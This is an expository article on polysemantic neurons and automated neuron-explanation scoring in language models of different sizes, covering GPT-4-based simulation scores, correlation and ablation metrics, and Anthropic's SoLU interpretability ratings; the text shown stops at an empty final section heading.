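# Polysemantic neurons and automated explanation scores in language models of different sizes

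## What a neuron is and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but the training process sets the billions of numerical weights and leaves no description of what they compute. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. One long-standing approach is to study the smallest parts of the network, its neurons, and try to identify what each one responds to.

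Researchers used to explain neurons by hand, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. In 2023 the AI company OpenAI had another language model, GPT-4, write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, which it had released in 2019 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Each explanation's score was roughly the correlation between the activity it predicted and the neuron's real activity. The method worked poorly on larger models. This could mean several things, and telling them apart requires care with words that people in the field often use loosely.

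### Inside the feedforward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward module, usually called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each module uses the current vector at a position to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. The running sum of these updates is the residual stream.

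Write h for the residual-stream vector at one position. In the notation of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the MLP first computes

$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$$

and then adds W_out m + b_out to the stream. The matrices W and the offsets b are learned weights. The function φ is nonlinear and acts on each number separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The vector m is usually several times longer than h. A neuron is one coordinate of m.

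For a single neuron i, the formula reduces to m_i = φ(w_i · h + b_i), where w_i is the i-th row of W_in. The dot product measures how strongly h points in the direction w_i, the offset b_i sets a threshold, and φ suppresses values below it. The result, m_i, is the neuron's activation. It scales a fixed vector, the neuron's column of W_out, and the scaled vector is added to the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The activation is computed at every token, and the neuron "fires" where the value is large. Over a text, each neuron therefore produces a series of numbers, one per token, and an explanation of the neuron has to account for this series.

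Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, which multiplies the activations by a second projection of h. In these models, a neuron is still a coordinate of the intermediate vector.

### Why single neurons might mean something

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a noun being plural. The field has no agreed definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) requires a feature to be a property that most humans would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows that a model may also use concepts that have no natural human description. This difference matters a good deal when someone tries to describe a neuron in words.

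A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Researchers more often picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and a direction can involve many neurons. The case for looking at single neurons rests on the function φ. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this case by contrasting neurons with parts of the network that have no such function.

Everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix multiplication, setting aside a normalisation step that hardly affects the argument. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated all those matrices to match, the model would have entirely different coordinates but exactly the same outputs. In theory, then, there is no more reason to expect coordinate 17 of the residual stream to have a meaning than any other direction.

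Inside the MLP, rotating the input to the nonlinearity φ and undoing the rotation afterward changes what the layer computes. If φ is ReLU, it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A layer whose axes matter in this way has a privileged basis. A feature that lies along one axis has its own threshold, while a feature spread over many axes shares each threshold with any other features on that axis. This creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh it.

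The theory that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary also needs a caveat. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 1,280 residual coordinates and found that some 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Versions trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed essentially the same, so this behavior was not necessary for performance. The three researchers tentatively attribute it to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

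### A clean neuron and a mixed one

Some neurons appear to be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one coherent feature. Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons by training simple classifiers that could use only one or a few neurons to recognise a given feature. In layer 6 of a one-billion-parameter model, they found neuron 3108, which responds to code in the programming language Go. Many languages have the keyword "return", but this neuron fires on it only when the surrounding code is Go. When the researchers fixed neurons of this kind at zero, the model's predictions got worse on text of the relevant type and hardly changed elsewhere.

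*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated features, is called polysemantic.

Two unrelated examples are enough to make a neuron look polysemantic. Showing that a neuron is monosemantic is harder, because it requires ruling out every rare feature the neuron might also respond to, across billions of tokens. The boundaries of a feature can also be hard to define. The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied also fire on French names in English text, and many of their code neurons stop firing inside code comments.

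A neuron's top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly, can be very misleading about what it responds to. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of a 70-million-parameter model fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But when Gurnee and colleagues looked at its top 20 examples out of 10 billion tokens, 16 were of the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those examples would have thought the neuron responded to a single pattern.

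### What an explanation covers

"Explaining" a neuron could mean saying which inputs make it fire, what its firing does to the rest of the computation, or how the weights cause it to fire. OpenAI's explanations only describe the inputs, in a short phrase. Its researchers give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or add one to a count of sentences, and the same phrase would describe either. Since the phrase describes a correlation in ordinary text, it may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. So a perfect score would still leave much of the neuron's role unknown, and the fall in scores concerns only how well short phrases capture when neurons fire.

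### What "larger" means

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, or weights. Larger models have more layers and more neurons in each layer. Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, has six layers of 2,048 neurons, about 12 thousand in all. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, about 524 thousand in all. The language models that Dravid and colleagues compared had from about 40 thousand neurons, near 100 million parameters, to about 2 million neurons, near 30 billion parameters.

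Over that range, parameters grow roughly 300-fold and neurons only 50-fold. Parameters grow faster because each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, so neurons in a wider model have more weights. Each neuron in a wider model also tends to matter less. Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off one French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average, compared with 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B.

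Comparisons across size need families of models that come in several sizes and whose weights anyone can download, since otherwise outsiders cannot record the activations. Four families do most of the work:

- GPT-2, from OpenAI, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters
- Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion
- OPT, from Meta, which Dravid and colleagues used from 125 million up to 30 billion
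- Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, which they used from 1.5 billion up to 32 billion

Pythia is the most useful of these for isolating the effect of size, because EleutherAI trained every model in it on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens. Depth and width still change together, though, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI suspected that its method did badly on larger models because their later layers are harder to explain, in which case depth would be part of the cause.

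### Three statements that people run together

"This neuron is hard to explain", "this neuron is polysemantic" and "this model uses superposition" are different claims, though it is easy to infer each from the one before. With one exception, each can be true without the others.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If a layer does this, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature, because the layer has fewer neurons than features. But observing polysemantic neurons does not establish that a layer uses superposition, because superposition is only one proposed cause of polysemanticity.

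Bricken and colleagues give a small example of how a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. The model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token perfectly when A is present, but otherwise it can only split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors this neuron. This is not superposition because the neuron stores only "A or B", and a later layer could not recover which of the two was present. The same team also trained real models in which only one neuron could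 be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) adds an example from arithmetic. A network can compute the product of x and y as (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. Some of its neurons will then fire when either number is large, and will look polysemantic to anyone who interprets them in terms of x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room to represent both separately. Chan did not demonstrate such a case in a real language model, and thought that superposition probably does cause a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity.

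How hard a neuron is to explain is a separate matter, since it depends partly on who is explaining it. OpenAI's researchers point out that a neuron might be hard to describe briefly because it represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that humans have no words for. A commenter on Chan's post imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. Its activity rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic. Some real cases may be similar. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that Cammarata proposed in 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a model generalising across related patterns. If that is right, some inputs that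 look unrelated to a human reader are in fact related.

A polysemantic neuron can be easy to explain. "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" describes one well in nine words. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a way to give one neuron several descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's activity into separate meanings and explain each. Their explanations track the neuron's real activations significantly better than explanations from a single pass. A single short phrase may therefore score low because it is short.

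### The question

Explanation scores fall as the explained model grows, and there are at least three possible reasons. Neurons in larger models may mix more features. Their features may also be more abstract, so that even a neuron that responds to only one is hard to describe in a phrase. Or the method may be at fault because it explains neurons briefly and one at a time. More than one of these could be true. If neurons mix more features, measures of polysemanticity that don't use written explanations should also show an increase. If features are more abstract, some neurons should be coherent but hard to describe. If the method is at fault, the drop in scores should shrink as the method improves.

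## How an explanation of a neuron is scored

OpenAI's method uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one whose neurons the researchers want to understand, here GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The explainer writes a short phrase about each neuron, and the simulator uses that phrase to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a text. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. If the phrase describes the neuron well, a simulator given only the phrase should predict the neuron's activity, so the accuracy of the prediction serves as the phrase's score.

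### Writing the explanation

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure closely, since they were trying to improve it. OpenAI ran 60,000 random passages from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activation of every neuron at every token. For each neuron it then picked out the five passages with the highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the figures as 50,000 passages and the top 20.)

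The explainer received the five passages as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, along with a few solved examples of the task. It then wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. The list format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. The average prompt was over 2,300 tokens, and most of the models Lee and colleagues used could handle only about 4,000, so there was little room to show the explainer more passages.

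OpenAI used top-activating passages because they led to better explanations than random passages did. But these passages can give a false picture of the neuron, as the German words did for neuron 111.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off with sparse autoencoder latents, the units of a separate network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active components out of many. Explanations based only on the top-activating examples were often concise and fitted those examples, but missed the rest of the latent's activity. Explanations based on examples from every level of activation were sometimes too broad to be useful.

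### Correlating prediction with truth

The simulator predicts the neuron's activations on passages that the explainer has not seen. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes how OpenAI extracted these predictions. The prompt contains the explanation and the tokens of a passage, with each token's activation marked as unknown. For each token, the simulator assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average. If it gives 0 a probability of 70% and 10 a probability of 30%, the predicted activation is 3. When the probability is spread across low and high numbers, the prediction therefore falls in between. A single pass through the model produces the predictions for the whole passage.

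The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. Write a_i for the true activation at token i and â_i for the predicted one, with bars for averages. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where the sums run over every token of every scoring passage, pooled together. A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Liu and colleagues used the same definition in 2026 for their work on neurons with several meanings.

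For example, a neuron's true activations on a five-token passage might be 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, while the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both series average 2. The true values differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 and the predicted values by −2, −2, 8, −2, −2. The products of the paired differences add up to 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the true values and 80 for the predictions, so the correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

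The simulator missed one of the two activations entirely and still scored almost perfectly, because that activation was small. If it had predicted the small activation and missed the large one, giving 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, the correlation would have been exactly zero. The score depends mostly on a neuron's strongest activations, so leaving the weaker ones out of an explanation lowers the score only slightly.

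The scale of the predictions does not affect the score, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlation unchanged. A simulator that predicted 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 would also score 0.97. This is convenient because the simulator predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 and has no information about the neuron's real units.

### Top passages and random passages

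Scoring an explanation on random passages would show how well it describes the neuron in ordinary text, but most neurons fire rarely. A neuron that is active in one passage in a thousand will be inactive throughout ten random passages about 99% of the time, which leaves the simulator almost no activity to predict. Getting enough activity would take hundreds of passages per neuron, and running GPT-4 on all of them for every neuron in the model would be expensive.

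OpenAI therefore also used top-and-random scoring, which tests explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), each published score for GPT-2 XL is based on five passages of each kind. Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason for the mixture. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activity, and top-and-random scoring roughly tests how well the method would work if that problem were solved. Scores on random passages alone were lower.

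Mixing top and random passages makes some errors very hard to detect. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. The mistake could affect the score only if one of the five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. So the explanation will almost certainly get an excellent score, although half of what it predicts is wrong. In a blog post, EleutherAI makes the same complaint about broad explanations in general, noting that a simulator could mark the word "stop" wherever it appears, whatever the context, and still achieve a high correlation.

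Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested this more systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). They took correct labels for where a concept occurs and either deleted half of them at random or added false ones. A reliable score should drop in both cases. Plain correlation over the whole dataset passed this test, but top-and-random scoring failed.

Under top-and-random scoring, it is also possible to score fairly well just by knowing which passages are the top ones, which is easier than describing a neuron. Half of the passages are full of strong activations and the other half contain mostly weak ones, so no knowledge of individual tokens is needed. Chen tested this on 400 of OpenAI's neurons by predicting 1 for every token of the five top passages and 0 everywhere else. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not told which passages were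 the top ones, so it did not get its scores this way. Still, the comparison shows that a score around 0.2 implies little about knowing which words a neuron responds to.

### Ablation scoring and other alternatives

Correlation was a substitute for a more demanding test, which OpenAI called ablation scoring. Here the researchers put the simulator's predictions into the subject model in place of the neuron's real activations and measure how much the model's output changes. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the score is

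$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}$$

m(x) denotes the model's next-token probabilities at each position of a text x. In m(x, n=s(x)), the simulated activations s(x) replace those of neuron n, and in m(x, n=μ), the neuron is fixed at its average value μ. AvgJSD is the average over token positions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. E_x is an average over texts.

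The denominator measures how much the output changes when the neuron is held constant, so that it carries no information about the text. The numerator measures how much the output changes when the simulation replaces the neuron. If the average divergence is 0.010 with the neuron held constant and 0.002 with the simulation, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does no better than a constant scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

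Unlike correlation, this test measures whether errors in the simulation affect the model's output. But it takes more computation, because researchers have to run the subject model again with altered activations for every neuron and every passage, while correlation needs only the activations already recorded. They also have to rescale the simulated values to match the neuron's real ones before inserting them, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score and mostly used correlation. It also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case the explainer had found phrases that helped the simulator but meant nothing to a human reader.

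Later researchers, most of them working on sparse autoencoder latents, have often used scores that take less compute. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and judges whether whole passages activate the neuron or latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the explanation.

An explanation can also be scored by having a language model write new text to fit it. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), the score is how much this text raises the activation, measured in standard deviations. Scores from these different methods are not comparable. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would be far above the average for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

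### The results for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of them. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or roughly 0.6%. According to OpenAI, a score of 0.8 means that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it is most active. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers.

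The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In Chen's sample of 400 neurons, the average score was 0.160 and the median was 0.099, so a minority of well-explained neurons pulls the average up. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.16 to less than 3%. OpenAI also found that scores fell in later layers.

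Even the low scores contain some information about the neurons. Chen gave the same explanations and passages to a different simulator, a commercial model named Jev, which averaged 0.197. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each neuron had one written for another neuron, the average dropped to 0.017. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.125 with the correct explanations. These gaps between simulators are fairly large relative to the scores, and they do not come from the neurons or the explanations, which were the same throughout.

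Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4 as the explainer and a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12. Neurons that had all scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data averaged only 0.23 with OpenAI's own prompt format. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of this drop. Selection probably accounts for another part, because if a score depends partly on luck, neurons chosen for high scores will tend to score lower the second time.

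A neuron's score probably depends partly on chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same autoencoder latents on several random draws of passages from one body of text. A latent's simulation score on one draw essentially did not predict its score on another, but average scores over many latents were much steadier. If neurons behave similarly, a single neuron's score means little by itself, and comparisons between models should use averages over many neurons.

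### What a low score can mean

A steady average is easier to interpret if the simulator's errors are split into two kinds, measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predicted activity that occurs, and recall is the share of the real activity that the explanation predicts. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image model that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of only two thirds, because it misses the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of one half, because it also predicts activity for the three wild animals.

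Under some simplifying assumptions, the explanation score depends only on these two quantities. Suppose that a neuron is either on or off at each token and that the simulator also predicts only on or off. Let p be the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is on, q the fraction on which the simulator predicts that it is on, and t the fraction on which both are true. Precision is then t/q, recall is t/p, and the formula for the correlation reduces to

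$$r = \frac{t - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

If activity is rare, p and q are small. The product pq is then negligible next to t, unless the prediction is little better than chance, and 1 − p and 1 − q are close to 1. This leaves

$$r \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{pq}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{q}\cdot\frac{t}{p}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds equally strongly to k features that are equally common and never present at the same token. If the explanation names only one of them and the simulator detects it perfectly, every prediction of activity is correct, so precision is 1. The explanation covers only 1/k of the neuron's activity, so recall is 1/k and the score is about 1/√k.

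By contrast, a neuron might respond to a single feature that is hard to put into words, so the simulator makes mistakes in both directions. Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 for a sample of GPT-4's explanations. If this neuron's explanation had the same precision and recall, its score would be √(0.64 × 0.50), or about 0.57.

| Neuron and explanation | Precision | Recall | Approximate score |
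|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one named | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Three features, one named | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| One feature, hard to describe | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Four features, one named | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A neuron that mixes three easy features would thus get almost the same score as a neuron with one difficult feature. If scores fell from 0.71 to 0.57 between a small model and a large one, the scores alone would not show whether the neurons had gone from two features to three or their features had become harder to describe.

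Real neurons violate this illustration's assumptions to varying degrees. The assumption that the neuron is rarely on is the least troublesome. If a neuron with two features is on for 1% of tokens, the exact correlation is 0.705 and the approximation gives 0.707. Even at 10%, the exact correlation is 0.69.

The on/off assumption is more doubtful. Paulo and colleagues argue that an on/off prediction could capture most of the variation in autoencoder latents, which are inactive on nearly all text, but neuron activity tends to be more graded. Suppose a neuron has four equally common features and responds to one with a strength of 10 and to the other three with a strength of 2. An explanation that names only the strong feature scores √(100/112), or about 0.94, because the score depends on the squared activations. This neuron is clearly polysemantic, but its score would place it among the best-explained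 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The derivation also assumes that the scoring passages contain each feature as often as ordinary text does, which is not true of top-and-random passages. The error rates from Huang and colleagues show how much this can matter, because they come from explanations that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or higher, well above the 0.57 that the formula gives. Huang and colleagues wrote sentences to test each explanation, so they caught mistakes like the "2001" one that ten passages would usually miss.

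Reporting precision and recall separately would only partly help. An explanation of a polysemantic neuron can have high precision and low recall, but so can the explanation "dog" for the pet neuron, which responds to one coherent concept that the explainer described too narrowly. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at the activity the explanation missed and decide whether it belongs with the rest. This is easy for dogs and cats, but when a concept has no common name, the person judging may do no better than the explainer did.

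## Scores and human ratings as the explained model grows

OpenAI's automated scores fell steeply as the subject model grew. A year earlier, Anthropic researchers had judged neurons by eye in models of very different sizes. In ordinary models, they found almost no change in how explainable the neurons were. These are the two main direct comparisons of neuron explainability across language model sizes, and they appear to conflict.

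### Falling scores at OpenAI

Steven Bills, who ran this part of the 2023 project at OpenAI, varied the sizes of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger explainers slowly improved the results, and larger simulators predicted better, though still not as well as people. They write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows.

OpenAI's guess that later layers lower the scores of larger models fits the drop in scores from early to late layers inside GPT-2 XL. If neurons in layer 40 are harder to explain than those in layer 10 in any model, a 48-layer model will have a lower average score than a 12-layer one, even if their neurons are otherwise alike.

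Some neurons that Elhage and colleagues found suggest why late layers might be hard to explain. One neuron in a final layer fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. An explainer that looks for a pattern in the input could easily describe this neuron as firing on "st". That description would predict far too much activity, since whether the neuron fires also depends on which word the model is about to write.

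### Separating depth from size

Whether extra layers lower a model's average score depends on how the neurons in those layers score. Suppose a small model has four layers with average scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and two larger models have eight layers each, with all layers in the three models the same size. The small model's overall average is 0.225. Model A has the same scores in its first four layers and averages 0.10 in each of the other four, so its overall average is about 0.16. In Model B, each score from the small model applies to two layers, so the overall average is still 0.225.

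| Model | Average score in each layer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.225 |
| A | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.163 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.225 |

Model A's average explanation score is more than a quarter lower than the small model's, although none of its first four layers is harder to explain. Model B has as many layers as Model A, but its average score is the same as the small model's.

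The obvious remedy is to compare matching layers, but layers can be matched by number or by relative depth. Model A looks no worse than the small model when layers are matched by number, since layer 2 scores 0.25 in both. It looks worse when they are matched by relative depth, because the small model's layer 2 and Model A's layer 4 are both halfway through, and the score drops from 0.25 to 0.15. The same data could therefore support either "larger models are harder to explain at every depth" or "no layer gets worse". Model B looks the same as the small model by relative depth but better by layer number, since its layer 4 scores 0.25 and the small model's scores 0.15.

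OpenAI's guess can account for the falling scores only if real models resemble Model A, and the evidence on this is thin. In the models Elhage and colleagues explored, early layers often assembled tokens into words and phrases, middle layers dealt with more abstract material, and late layers turned words back into tokens. The layers that produce the output are at the end of a model of any depth, which favors Model B. But a model of any size may need only a few layers to assemble words. Most of the layers added to a larger model would then be in the middle, and if middle layers are hard to explain, the result would look more like Model A. Elhage and colleagues call their description very preliminary.

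Width usually grows along with depth. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to compare models that have the same number of layers.

### Anthropic's alternative activation function

Elhage and colleagues tested whether changing the activation function, the φ in the MLP formula, would make neurons easier to interpret. They trained ordinary and modified models at a range of sizes, from one layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. The ordinary models served as a baseline, but they also show how neurons change with size, although that was not the study's purpose.

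Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies each input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that one input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They named the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

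The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons in the layer, so a strongly active neuron reduces the output of the others. In a layer with four neurons, a feature that lies along a single neuron might give the input (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95, so the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of the input's length. A feature of the same length spread evenly over the four neurons gives the input (2, 2, 2, 2). Each neuron's share is then ¼, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only 25% of the input's length. Training with this function therefore favors putting features on individual neurons.

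In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the modified models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis would predict such a loss, because if a model benefits from storing features along overlapping directions, anything that discourages this should hurt its performance.

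The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard spread, after the SoLU. With this addition, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Unfortunately, the LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU was for. The denominator in the formula is the same number for every neuron in the layer, so dividing by it only shrinks the whole vector, and LayerNorm cancels any such change of scale:

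$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Here the multiplication is done neuron by neuron, so a feature that SoLU has suppressed can return to full strength before it reaches the rest of the model. The researchers read the activations before the LayerNorm, where the feature is still suppressed, so they could overlook it.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were using this route to "smuggle" features through in small activations. One of them checked a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm. The difference was striking, though the check was informal and the researcher knew which set each example came from. SoLU may make some features easier to find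 while hiding others.

### What the raters found

Some of the study's authors rated neurons for interpretability without knowing which kind of model each came from. For each neuron, a rater typically looked at 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's firing marked in shades of red. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a rule or category that explained the firing, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

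The raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five depths (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They also judged 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for 660 neurons in total.

| Depth | Ordinary models | SoLU models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The model with only the LayerNorm fell about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the gain may not come from SoLU itself.

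The share of interpretable neurons hardly changed in ordinary models, but 60 neurons is a small sample. A rough calculation that pools the four smaller models and treats the neurons as independent gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points for the change at 64 layers. The observed fall of 2 points is therefore compatible with a real change anywhere between a rise of 11 points and a fall of 15, which would take the share from 35% to 20%. The study is decent evidence against a collapse at 64 layers but weak evidence against a milder decline.

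The SoLU models did get worse. Their share fell by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the drop is probably not due to chance. At 64 layers, the SoLU model had about 25 neurons to the ordinary model's 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues did not know why SoLU helped less at 64 layers. They suggested that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. If so, ordinary models should get worse too, unless the neurons that pass in them are mostly simple ones. They also suggested that something about deep models or their training weakens SoLU's effect. Another difference was that the softmax in the larger models ran over blocks of neurons rather than the whole layer, because the layer was split across several processors, but informal tests suggested that this hardly mattered.

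SoLU models fell 16 points further than ordinary models, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points. Neurons in both kinds of model could therefore have become harder to interpret at the same rate, in which case the contrast needs no explanation.

The raters also disagreed about what counts as interpretable. One accepted only about 20% of neurons from ordinary models, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% from SoLU models. After the ratings were unblinded, the team discussed the difference and found that the stricter rater had been less willing to overlook weak activations. For ordinary models, this difference in standards had ten times the effect of moving from a small model to one with 50 billion parameters.

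Elhage and colleagues noticed a different effect of size while informally exploring the SoLU models. Some neurons in small models seemed to split into several neurons in larger ones. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written in base 16) was replaced by neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Neurons like these become more specific as the model grows, but we would expect the opposite if every neuron simply took on more features. Elhage and colleagues mention several such cases but did not count how often neurons split.

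### Later doubts about top examples

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons that passed this test would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers design models to have clean top activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* cites related work in which explanations based only on the highest activations were easy to manipulate.

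This is a bigger problem for the SoLU results than for those from the ordinary models, since nobody designed the ordinary models to do well on the test. Still, the flat trend from 35% to 33% covers only the strongest activations, so the rest of a neuron's activity may or may not become more mixed as models grow.

### How both results could be right

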